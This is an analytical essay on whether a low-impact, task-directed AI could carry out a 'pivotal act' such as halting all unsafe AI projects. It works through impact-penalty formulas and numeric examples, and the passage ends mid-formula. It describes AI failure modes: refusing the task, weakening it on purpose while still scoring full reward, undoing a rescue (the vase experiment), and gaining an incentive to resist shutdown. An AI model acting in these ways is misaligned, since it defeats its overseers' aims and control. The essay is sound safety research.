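# Whether a Task-Limited, Low-Impact AI Could Carry Out a Pivotal Act

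## Pivotal acts, task-directed AI and impact penalties

Researchers who worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity have asked for years whether one carefully limited AI could protect the world from all the others. In the most concrete version of this question, a team builds a very capable AI and orders it to stop every project that is about to build an unsafe AI, and to disturb nothing else. If the AI could do this one job and then stop, the team would never have to teach it what a good future looks like or trust it to run one.

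The two halves of the order are in tension, because AI projects run in many countries, with companies, data centres and governments behind them, and stopping them all would change a great deal. Whether the order makes sense depends on the ideas of the pivotal act, task-directed AI and the impact penalty. Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He wrote most of its pages on AI alignment, the problem of building AI that does what its makers intend. The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of what human minds can do, and possibly far more.

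### What counts as a pivotal act

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines the term as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The page also gives a definition that is easier to apply, in which a pivotal act upsets the current gameboard by securing a win for humanity or making one drastically more likely.

Yudkowsky's examples mark the boundary better than either definition. Curing cancer doesn't count as pivotal, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Neither does making a billion dollars on the stock market, nor an expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very smart. Human enhancement counts if the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today. So does a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, meaning AIs far beyond human ability with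 goals that would destroy us. Ideally, he adds, this prevention would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. He considers a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies a borderline case.

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. Someone who learns that their project matters less than they thought may be tempted to argue that it could still be relevant by some longer route. His main example is an AI so tightly confined that it can only show whether chosen theorems have proofs in standard set theory. This AI would be very safe, and one could argue that it is pivotal because it would help mathematicians and mathematics helps alignment research. Yudkowsky excludes it because it would be only one of many contributors to mathematical progress, and because nobody can name a theorem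 whose provability would save the world.

He contrasts this with an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. That would not save the world either, since the fifty would still have to solve alignment and might fail. But nobody else would have researchers like these, who could do a century of thinking in less than four days. The sensible strategy after the event would be very different from the one before it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky means by the word.

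He also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck of many ordinary cards and a few aces until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad ones. The ordinary cards are things like chess programs and voice assistants, and dealing any number of them leaves the aces in the deck. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal even though the game continues. A card that slowed the dealing by 1%, or raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, would not be pivotal.

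That last exclusion is a little strange, because adding one percentage point to civilisation's chance of survival is worth more than almost anything else a person could achieve. Yudkowsky himself calls such a card highly desirable. He concedes that this sorting would be unnecessary if people could put solid numbers on how much each intervention helps, but he doubts that they can, so the threshold remains a matter of judgment.

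Older texts use "pivotal" more broadly. When Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015, it covered disasters as well as rescues, so an AI that converted the universe into paperclips (the field's stock example of a worthless goal) counted as a pivotal event. A question like "how hard is the easiest pivotal event?" therefore had two unrelated answers, since destroying the world is presumably much easier than saving it. By late 2021 researchers had narrowed the word to good acts. They called the bad ones "existential catastrophes" and used "astronomically significant event" for both.

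The term spread at about the same time, after MIRI published a series of conversations on its views, and people began to use it loosely. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a 2022 forum post, criticizes applying the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reply to the post sensibly suggests that a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for turning it into lasting safety, so six years are enough if the plan needs six years. An AI that stopped unsafe projects for a while would create a delay of this sort, and its value would depend on what people did with the time.

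### Why such an act seems necessary

Making one AI perfectly safe does not protect anyone from an unsafe AI that someone else builds. Yudkowsky bases his argument on this point in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He argues that GPUs, the chips used to train large AI models, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. So once one group can build a world-destroying AI, groups with less computing power will soon be able to build one too. He estimates that five more will be able to within two years of the leader.

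Yudkowsky assumes that at least one of the groups able to build dangerous AI will be careless. He argues that if the leading group builds only something harmless, another group will build the dangerous version later. An agreement among all the powerful actors to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. He concludes that the leading group must use its AI to prevent the others from finishing while it still has few or no rivals. His placeholder for the act that would do this is "burn all GPUs". He does not advocate it, and he describes it as a mild overestimate of the power the real act would take.

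The time limit is approximate. In the same list, Yudkowsky gives Facebook's AI laboratory six months to catch up, an open-source group a year, and unnamed others "six months or three years", and he doesn't explain how he arrived at any of these figures. But his argument requires only that the interval be shorter than the time people would take to solve alignment completely or agree on a worldwide halt. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, he says an adequate project needs the resources for a lead of a year or more over less cautious competitors, and a pivotal act would have to be completed within that lead.

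The step from "somebody must change the situation" to "one project must change it with a single act" is weaker. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch accepts that humanity should make a pivot but doubts that a single act should bring about all of it.

A later version of the argument drops the assumption that the late arrivals build misaligned AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supposes that builders have learned to make AGIs that follow orders. These AGIs then proliferate, and their owners face a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which whoever attacks first probably wins. The piece suggests that the first groups with such an AI would see this coming and would probably attempt a pivotal act, even at some risk. Because the danger comes from the owners, an AI ordered to stop only projects that had botched alignment would not remove it, so this version calls for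 a much wider order.

In Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, Yudkowsky uses the time limit to set two requirements for any proposed alternative to solving alignment. The alternative must be easier or safer than the easiest form of alignment that would still be pivotal, and its success must open a clear path to victory. The theorem-checking machine meets the first requirement but not the second.

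### Genies, sovereigns and oracles

Task-directed AI was supposed to meet both requirements. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. "Paint this car pink" is such an order, but "make the world as happy as possible" is not, because more effort could always make the world happier.

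The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already sorted advanced AIs along similar lines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, give his definitions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. An oracle only answers questions. Task-directed AI is another name for Bostrom's genie, and Yudkowsky treats the oracle as a special case of it.

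Bostrom thought the difference between a genie and a sovereign was small, since each type could more or less emulate the others, and he doubted that their ranking by safety was as obvious as it seems. A team that wants to confine a genie tightly, for instance, might do better to deny it physical access altogether and ask it for blueprints. The types differ in how people try to control them, and we can infer little from a genie's limits about what the same machine could do with different orders.

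Yudkowsky still has four reasons for thinking that a task-directed AI might be easier to build safely than a sovereign:

- It can check with its users before and during the work, provided that it notices when an order is ambiguous.
- Its designers can try to hold its power to the level that the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- A task happens in a limited region of space and time, and then it is over.
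- The users have to convey only what a safe performance of this one task looks like. Explaining "cure cancer" without dead patients or other side effects is hard, but it may be simpler than explaining everything that people value.

He expects a modest gain, writing that the change might bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the discussion under the page, he puts more than 50% on the sovereign being much harder to build. He also gives some probability to nearly all the difficulty lying in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case the sovereign would be only about 1% harder. A drawback of the genie is that its owners face temptation for as long as they can give it orders, whereas a sovereign's makers face it mainly during construction.

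Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the same discussion that the gain was real. He imagined a genie that consults a human, then replaced most of the consultations with the AI's prediction of what the human would have answered. The altered genie would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if the original would have failed anyway. He therefore thought that relying on real instructions adds little safety and is a heavy burden, because a person has to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. He also saw little hope of stating "do no harm" without predicting what the user would regard as harm.

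Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI that makes a burrito. He thought it was plausibly much easier to build an AI that makes one while avoiding unnecessary effects, and reports the large effects it does expect, than an AI that can predict what people would think of the long-run consequences of AI burrito-making. So the two men disagreed about whether "few side effects" is a simpler notion than "no harm", and the case for low-impact AI depends on Yudkowsky being right that it is.

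MIRI adopted a version of the idea in its strategy. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the institute wanted the first AGI to have only the capabilities needed to end the "acute risk period", the time during which a new AI could suddenly destroy the world. Limiting capabilities was meant to supplement extensive safety work, not replace it, since a good plan should succeed or fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended. The institute's leading figures have since changed their view. By 2024, according to a footnote that a reader quotes in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability and should enhance human minds first.

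### The impact penalty

A task that looks bounded can still lead to unbounded behaviour. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated this in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that picks actions with a high expected score. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, with no penalty for flooding the workshop or drowning Mickey. The probability that the cauldron is full never reaches 100%, because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Another bucket raises that probability from 99.9% to slightly more, so the broom keeps fetching water and the workshop floods.

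Nobody knows how to list all the missing terms. In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky discusses a different approach, which is to build an AI that avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding all large side effects. A list of forbidden effects depends on everything people care about, and it becomes inadequate once the AI can do something its designers never thought of. The hope is that "change as little as possible" has a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

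Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote this down as a formula for the AI's utility, the quantity that the AI tries to make as large as possible:

U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary score for the task, R is the penalty for the AI's impact on the world, and μ (mu) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. The designers give u an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach easily, and they leave R unbounded. If u could grow forever, the AI could always make up for the penalty on more disruption by making more paperclips. With the bound, it soon has almost nothing to gain from further disruption. An earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, already used this arrangement, with an AI that gains from each paperclip up to a thousand and from none after that.

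To illustrate how μ affects the broom, suppose that one careful filling gives a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron with an impact of 0.01, and that an army of brooms gives a 99.99% chance with an impact of 5.

| The broom's options | Expected u | R | U if μ = 0.0001 | U if μ = 0.1 | U if μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the cauldron once | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.998999 | 0.998 | −0.001 |
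| Raise an army of brooms | 0.9999 | 5 | 0.9994 | 0.4999 | −499.0001 |

With μ at 0.0001, the army scores highest and the workshop floods. With μ at 0.1, the broom fills the cauldron once. With μ at 100, the penalty for a single filling exceeds the reward, so the broom does nothing. The penalty works as intended only when μ is between two limits, which depend on the task.

The penalty also needs a baseline to compare the actual course of events with. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never successfully turned on. To define it precisely, they imagine that the starting signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it does not. R measures how far the probable futures given X differ from those given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein also recommend putting the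 AI in a sealed box, so that people outside cannot see whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from the AI's decisions, not from people's reactions to the existence of a working AI.

In Yudkowsky's version, the AI is already running and the baseline is a policy of doing nothing, π₀. The penalty for any other policy πₖ is proportional to the expected distance between its outcome and that of π₀, E‖(o|π₀) − (o|πₖ)‖, where o is the outcome. For the broom, both baselines lead to an empty cauldron and a dry floor. They could differ for an AI with impatient owners, who might try to repair it when it did nothing.

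Under both versions, the full cauldron adds to R just as the wet floor does, because it also differs from the baseline. The formula by itself cannot distinguish the intended effect, which the operators ordered, from a side effect. This hardly matters with a cauldron, because the intended effect is tiny.

### Two different objections

The literature's usual tasks for a low-impact AI are filling cauldrons, painting cars pink and curing cancer, none of which is a pivotal act. An AI that did these jobs safely would not give the world more time before someone built a dangerous one. Alex Turner, who has developed impact measures of his own, counts this among the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, because the first person to discard the penalty, or to set the AI's aggressiveness too high, causes a catastrophe. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* lists as an open problem describing a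 task that a limited AI could carry out and that would make great progress on the larger dilemma. A commenter on *Low impact*, the LessWrong copy of the Arbital page, would worry much less about AI if there were a simple, trainable concept of everything an AGI should not do that "left enough space to include pivotal acts".

People who doubt that there is enough space have two separate reasons, which they often run together.

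One reason is that the act is too large for a low-impact AI to choose. A world without unsafe AI projects is enormously different from one in which the AI does nothing, and Yudkowsky observes that the difference would extend to many galaxies that would otherwise be turned into paperclips. R becomes huge while u stays under its bound, so an AI that maximised U might decline the job, do it feebly or cancel the result afterwards. A smarter AI would do no better and might do worse, because it would foresee more of the consequences and count them in its penalty.

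The other reason is that the act is too hard for a weak AI to perform. Stopping rivals against their will takes a great deal of power, and Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that no AI could do it while being "passively safe", meaning too weak to do great harm whatever it aims at. If this claim is correct, it applies even to an AI with no impact penalty.

Two hypothetical cases show that a task's difficulty and its impact raise separate objections. Suppose someone discovers a short message that would end every dangerous AI project once the right people read it. A weak program could send it, but the effect on the world would still be vast, and the impact penalty would count all of it. Now suppose an AI proves an extremely hard theorem for operators who read the proof and then burn it. This takes great ability but changes almost nothing, so a low-impact AI would have no reason to refuse. The usual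 example of a pivotal act, a machine that burns all GPUs, faces both obstacles, which helps explain why the two have been conflated.

The two objections therefore need different answers. If designers could exempt the intended effect from the penalty, they would answer the first objection but still need a very powerful AI. Finding a pivotal act that a weak AI could carry out would answer the second, but it would not reduce the penalty for carrying out the act.

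The second objection is also only partly right, because Armstrong and Levinstein never relied on the AI being weak. They proposed their penalty as a way to make simple goals safe even in a superintelligence. Yudkowsky agrees that success would have to take this form. He writes that the builders of a safe system would have to run it in a regime where it could kill everybody and rely on its design to prevent that, much as a nuclear core needs active maintenance to keep it from melting down. Errors in that design would therefore be more dangerous than errors in a weak AI. A weak AI with a flawed penalty might flood a workshop, but a flaw in the penalty of an AI powerful enough to perform a pivotal act could be fatal the first time it mattered.

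## The argument that a low-impact AI would refuse, weaken or undo the act

The objection that a pivotal act is too large for a low-impact AI to choose takes only a few lines to state:

1. A pivotal act makes a very large difference to the future.
2. An impact penalty counts the differences between the actual course of events and the baseline.
3. If other groups would have built dangerous AIs and now will not, that is such a difference.
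4. Therefore a working penalty counts against the act.

Armstrong and Levinstein accept this reasoning even in a case where the act is clearly benign. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want an AI to aim the laser that would deflect it. They write that a single low-impact AI would not help, because the low-impact requirement rules out deflecting the asteroid. A world that the asteroid misses is very different from one that it hits, and the penalty counts that difference even though everyone wants the asteroid to miss.

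The conclusion is weaker than it may look, though, because the AI's choice also depends on the size of μ and on what exactly u rewards. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Low impact* directly raises the case of a pivotal act and describes failures subtler than refusal.

### Refusal, weakening and offsetting

An impact penalty can easily make the AI refuse. Suppose that stopping every unsafe project has an impact of R = 1,000 and that u cannot exceed 1. With μ at 0.1, which worked well for the broom and its cauldron, performing the act perfectly scores 1 − 100 = −99. Doing nothing scores 0, so the AI does nothing. The operators would at least notice the refusal, but they would lose part of their lead over the other projects and be tempted to lower μ until the AI acted.

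Lowering μ does not stop the AI from performing the act badly on purpose. Yudkowsky worries that the AI might carry out the act in whatever way is least likely to prevent the catastrophe. It could still earn the maximum u, because u measures something the operators can specify and check, which is rarely the thing they care about. Suppose they order the AI to disable a list of data centres, and u is 1 if every one of them is dark on Friday. One plan destroys the chips, which sets dangerous projects back by years and has an impact R of 1,000. Another plan trips the power supply in a way that engineers can repair within a month, and its R is 200. Both plans earn u = 1, so the repairable version scores higher at every positive μ. At μ = 0.0005, for example, it scores 0.9 and the destructive one scores 0.5.

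The AI could also complete the task, receive its score and then restore the danger. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged. For the pivotal act, he mentions "randomized Unfriendly-AI generators", presumably machines that produce a hostile AI often enough to return the risk to its old level.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of an agent undoing what it was rewarded for doing. The simulated agent lives on a grid with a conveyor belt, which carries a vase towards a drop that will break it. Taking the vase off the belt earns 50 points. An agent with no impact penalty nearly always took the vase off and left it there. Other agents were penalized for departing from a baseline in which the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. Under several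 of these penalties, the agent took the vase off, earned the points and then put the vase back on the belt. An intact vase was a departure from the baseline, so leaving it off the belt would have been penalized at every step.

The experiment shows that undoing a rescue can be the best policy under a plausible formula, without malice or a bug in the code. But a grid with one vase is much simpler than the real world, and the agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, without planning in any ordinary sense. The behaviour also disappeared under penalties that did not apply to the rescue itself.

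Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the incentive to the reward function. Designers reward the event that marks a task as complete. They assign no reward to the task's consequences, because nobody can list them all, although those consequences are often the reason for doing the task. The impact penalty still applies to the consequences, and no reward offsets it.

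Lowering μ to overcome refusal also creates an incentive to undo the act. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that this problem arises once an agent has taken a high-impact action, perhaps because some other incentive outweighed the penalty. An AI that carried out a pivotal act because its operators had lowered μ would be in this position, with a reason to reverse the act as far as it could, whatever harm that caused. Naiff and Goel think late reversals are the worst, because other people will have made decisions that rely on the change. For example, governments that had relaxed their controls on AI after a successful act would be badly placed if the danger came back.

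Operators can't forbid all undoing, because they want some of it. Lindner and colleagues repeat the example of a household robot that opens the front door to go shopping. It ought to close the door behind it, or the wind may knock something over. Similarly, a machine that had burned the world's GPUs ought to dismantle itself afterwards. Lindner and colleagues say the agent should reverse changes that serve as means to the task but leave the task's consequences alone. They knew of no baseline that separated the two, and they called offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

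One could instead reward the AI for the lasting result, so that u stays high only while the world remains free of hostile AI. The AI would then lose its reward if it refused to finish the job or undid it. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks to such rewards that apply here. First, a reward large enough to stop the AI from undoing the rescue may also be large enough to make it ignore the damage it does while guarding the result. Second, many tasks, including ridding the world of hostile AI, have no clear state that marks them as finished. Third, an AI that goes on collecting reward after the job is done has a reason to stop people from switching it off, which is dangerous in an AI that has just overpowered every rival project.

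### A worked example

Suppose the operators have solved all this, so that u measures the real and lasting success of the act on a scale from 0 to 1. They still have to choose μ. The numbers that follow are only illustrative.

An act with an impact of R = 1,000 can score above zero only if μ is below 0.001, because complete success is worth at most 1. The AI can perform it in two ways. Plan A is careful, has an impact of 1,000 and achieves 0.9 of the goal. Plan B is rougher, with an impact of 1,100, but it succeeds completely.

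| The AI's options | u | R | U if μ = 0.002 | U if μ = 0.0009 | U if μ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A (careful) | 0.9 | 1,000 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Plan B (rougher) | 1.0 | 1,100 | −1.2 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

At μ = 0.0005 the AI picks plan B, accepting 100 extra units of damage for a modest gain in reliability, because the penalty for those units is only 0.05 points. At the broom's old setting of 0.1, the penalty would have been 10 points, ten times the most the AI could earn.

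To raise its chance of success by one percentage point, the AI would accept up to 0.01/μ units of impact. This is 0.1 units at the broom's setting and 20 units at the setting that permits the act. In the earlier example, raising an army of brooms and flooding the workshop had an impact of 5, so at the second setting the AI would accept about four such floods for each percentage point.

Whether plan B is a mistake depends on what the extra damage is. If u is the probability that humanity survives, most people would accept a good deal of damage to raise it from 0.9 to 1. A contributor to the discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* argues that an AI whose penalty prevents only catastrophes would be unfit for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget, but that people might reserve it for reducing existential risk, where smaller harms are worth risking.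 On this view the AI is right to choose plan B. But the 100 units of damage could be a month of power cuts or a great many deaths, and the AI would make the same trade in both cases if the penalty rated them equally.

A low μ still gives some protection. At μ = 0.0005, the AI will refuse any plan with an impact above 2,000, because the penalty would exceed the largest possible reward. If human extinction had an impact of a million on this scale, the AI would never choose it. But the operators lose protection against plans with an impact between that of the act and this limit. This is a large loss, because the impact of the act is already enormous.

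If the impact penalty had a maximum, it could stop restraining the AI altogether. Yudkowsky warns that the intended consequence might "max out and blur" the impact measure. Once the act had pushed the penalty to its maximum, further damage would not increase it. Krakovna and colleagues tested a penalty that reached its maximum with the first irreversible change. To save a few steps, their agent pushed a box into a corner from which it could not be retrieved. The agent received the same penalty as it would have for moving the box without trapping it.

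### Searching for a safe setting

Armstrong and Levinstein consider the obvious way to choose μ unsafe. It would start high, where the AI does nothing, and be reduced step by step until the AI does something useful. They write that people might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might take them past the safe range into dangerous behaviour.

The worked example contains such a jump. Plan B scores higher than inaction once μ falls below 1/1,100, or about 0.00091. Plan A does so only below 0.0009, where plan B already scores higher than plan A. So no value of μ makes the AI choose plan A, the careful plan. If an operator gradually lowered μ, the AI would switch from doing nothing straight to plan B, the rougher one.

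This jump happens only with some numbers. If plan A achieved 0.95 and everything else stayed the same, the AI would choose it for any μ between 0.0005 and 0.00095. A safe range exists when the careful plan achieves more per unit of its total impact than the rougher plan's extra achievement per unit of extra impact. Nobody would know in advance whether a safe range existed, because they would need to know the success rate and impact of every plan the AI could think of.

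Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that in many cases there may be no safe range, a problem they call the central failure. The mere fact that the AI did something would be reported and discussed, and might affect economic policy and the whole later development of AI. An AI that could foresee this would have to either do nothing or have a large impact. This worry seems overcautious for most tasks, and their sealed box is meant to keep the AI's existence out of the news. But the worry seems right for a pivotal act, because no box could hide the sudden end of every large AI project.

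Naiff and Goel add that operators may fail to notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI may know of long-term effects of a plan that the people watching it can't see. They also doubt that the range would stay the same, since a setting that is safe for one task and level of ability may be unsafe for the next. Lindner and colleagues explain one reason for this. When small actions have large and unpredictable effects, such as changes in the weather, a penalty that counts those effects discourages every action, so the designers have to lower its weight before the agent will do anything. The weight is then too low to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to grow as the AI gets better at predicting, but they advise against making it predict less, since it can only avoid side effects that it foresees.

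Krakovna and colleagues avoided these problems in their experiments by trial and error. For each penalty on each grid, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, judged by a measure of the designers' true preferences that was hidden from the agent. That works when a failed trial only breaks a simulated vase. Operators can't try eight settings on a pivotal act, because the AI would carry out the act at the first setting that let it do anything. Practice on small tasks would also be a poor guide. In the illustrative numbers, the broom works well at 0.1 and the pivotal act needs less than 0.001, so the operators would have to give the order at a setting at least a hundred times looser than the one they had tested. Turner's worry about setting the aggressiveness too high applies to this step.

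### Whether "large" means the same thing twice

So far the argument's premises have been assumed. The first uses a very unusual measure of size, since Arbital defines a pivotal act by the difference it makes a billion years later. The impact penalty doesn't have to cover so long a period. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals compares events perhaps fifty years after the AI starts, and another lists variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A difference can therefore be vast by Arbital's definition and modest by these measures, or the reverse.

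If the penalty covers only the next year and hostile AI is three years away, the world with the pivotal act and the world without it would look much the same over that year. The differences would come from the means used, such as dark data centres, furious governments and a crash in technology share prices. The galaxies saved by the act would not enter R, and a pivotal act with gentle means might incur only a small penalty. So the argument works only if the penalty covers a long enough period to include the catastrophe the act prevents.

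Designers could try to exploit this by choosing a short horizon, but this would hide delayed disasters as well as delayed benefits. An AI with a one-year horizon would not be penalized for a poison that took effect in the thirteenth month. A billion-year horizon would not work either. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. A sensible horizon lies somewhere in between, probably decades. Yudkowsky expects careless groups to catch up with the leader within a few years, so if he is right, any horizon long enough to be safe would also be long enough to count the rescue. Somebody who thought hostile AI was a century away could reject this step, but they would have little reason to want a pivotal act now.

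### Whether a rescue counts as a change

People don't usually describe a rescue as a change. If an AI deflects an asteroid, the cities are still standing and everyone goes to work the next day. The asteroid would have changed things, so one might hope that a penalty on change would encourage the AI to stop it.

Some penalties use the state of the world when the AI started as the baseline. These would penalise a world of paperclips more than a world that survives, because the surviving world is closer to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline too, and the agent left the rescued vase where it was. But they also built a second grid, a sushi restaurant where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and nobody can restore the dish once it is eaten. Under two of the three kinds of penalty, agents that compared the world with its starting state took the dish off the belt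 to keep it from being eaten, although they could have reached their own goal just as quickly without touching it.

An AI that protected the present state of the world from hostile AI would have the same reason to prevent new medicines, elections and births, since these also change it. Naiff and Goel drop the starting-state baseline for this reason, writing that such stagnation "does not seem desirable in the real world". Under that baseline, the AI would also be penalized for the means of the act, since burning a GPU changes the starting state.

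The usual alternative is to compare the world with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The rescue then counts in full as impact, and the premise holds. But with this baseline, the AI also gets no penalty for harm that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, which would crash if it did nothing. The car gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the passenger, because the crash would have spilled it too. People who order a pivotal act believe that the world is heading for catastrophe without it, so by their reckoning the AI would get no penalty for damage that the catastrophe would have caused.

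Yudkowsky's formula penalizes a plan by the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome of doing nothing. Suppose that hostile AI kills everyone with probability p if the AI does nothing, and that D is the distance between a living world and a dead one, ignoring when the deaths occur. A plan that is certain to save everyone changes the outcome only in the cases where they would have died, so its penalty is pD. A plan in which the AI itself kills everyone changes the outcome only in the cases where they would have lived, so its penalty is (1 − p)D. The plan that saves everyone therefore gets the larger penalty whenever p is above one half, and at p = 0.9 its penalty is nine times as large.

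This means we can no longer assume that extinction would always lie far above the limit set by 1/μ, though it doesn't mean that the AI would choose the massacre, because u gives it no reward for one. The people most convinced that a pivotal act is necessary put p highest, and if the AI agreed with them, its penalty would protect them least. An AI that had a short horizon or doubted the danger would behave better.

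### If only the intended effect is large

The penalty treats good and bad changes alike by design. In a passage quoted in the *best reasons for pessimism* discussion, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says he finds it hard to combine objectivity (no dependence on human values), safety and usefulness, and he expects a strong tradeoff between usefulness and the other two. The pivotal act only partly fits his expectation, because a large act does not necessarily have large side effects.

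Suppose the act has one enormous intended effect and few side effects. Of plan A's 1,000 units of impact, 995 are the intended effect and 5 are side effects. Plan B has the same intended effect and 105 units of side effects. As before, if the penalty counts all impact, no μ makes the AI choose plan A. If the penalty counted only side effects, plan A would score 0.9 − 5μ and plan B would score 1 − 105μ, so the AI would choose plan A for any μ between 0.001 and 0.18. That wide safe range would include 0.1, the setting at which the operators had tested the broom.

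In this case, the argument proves that a penalty on all change cannot both strictly limit side effects and permit the act. It doesn't rule out an AI carrying out the act with small side effects. An AI with no penalty might happen to choose plan A, or operators might find another way to make it careful.

If the AI were ordered to complete the task and then minimise impact, it could no longer refuse, but it would still have a reason to weaken or reverse the intended effect. Yudkowsky's example of the constant death rate involves an order of this form. Only exempting the intended effect from the impact penalty would remove the motives to refuse, weaken and undo the act, and he doubts that anyone can state the exemption without saying which consequences are good.

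The side effects of stopping every unsafe project might also be enormous. Hospitals, banks and telephone networks run on the same kinds of chips as those projects, and in some of the same buildings. If no plan could spare them, exempting the intended effect from the penalty would not make the proposal work, and a strict penalty would correctly make the AI refuse.

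## How the verdict depends on the way impact is measured

In the argument for refusal, R is a number that grows with the difference an AI makes. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate it, and the same act can have an enormous R under one formula and an R near zero under another.

To compare the formulas, suppose an AI shuts down every advanced AI chip factory for ten years, then lets the factories restart and switches itself off. Existing chips keep working, so hospitals and banks carry on. Suppose instead that the AI uses the same methods to shut down every insulin factory for ten years, a harmful act of about the same size, and many people with diabetes die. A good measure would allow the chip halt and block the insulin halt. It would also restrain the AI during those ten years, when it is powerful enough to keep a worldwide industry shut.

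### Distance between world states

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world with millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the night-time brightness of the South Pole. One of their penalties is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here w is a possible world, and V_w is the complete list of the variables' values in that world. Each list has one probability if the AI switches on (X) and another if it doesn't (¬X), and R is the largest difference between those two probabilities for any list.

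The formula compares probabilities because even a trivial act changes the exact course of events. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently and decides a very close election. Nobody could have predicted how the apricots would affect the result, so the probabilities hardly change and the breakfast counts as low-impact.

Taken literally, though, the formula would give both halts almost no penalty. Suppose one variable records whether the chip factories are running, and a hundred others are each equally likely to come out high or low. Without the AI, every complete list that includes running factories has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰. With the AI, every complete list that includes idle factories does. The largest gap is therefore 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, even though the AI has certainly shut the factories. Adding more variables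 shrinks R further. R would be large only if the AI forced the world into one very precise pattern. R also can't exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein want a penalty with no upper bound. They say "softer" versions of the maximum could work.

Naiff and Goel give a version that compares the variables one at a time:

R = E‖Φ(s_t) − Φ_t^b‖∞

Φ(s_t) is the list of values at time t, Φ_t^b is the list in the baseline, and ‖ ‖∞ gives the largest single difference between them. The chip halt and the insulin halt have equally large R, because each would cut output from normal to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein's fifty-year proposal gives the same verdict. It measures how much data about the later world an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on, and for either halt a few old newspapers would be enough.

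These measures also do little to restrain the AI during the act. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set every variable to any value. The variables therefore have to reveal the AI's impact while it is still gathering power, before it makes sweeping changes. This could work for an AI that makes paperclips. But operators who order a worldwide halt have to permit a sweeping change in chip output. Once chip output has changed as much as it can, smaller changes in the other variables do not increase the measured impact, which is the largest difference in any one variable.

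### Lost reachability

Krakovna and colleagues penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ]

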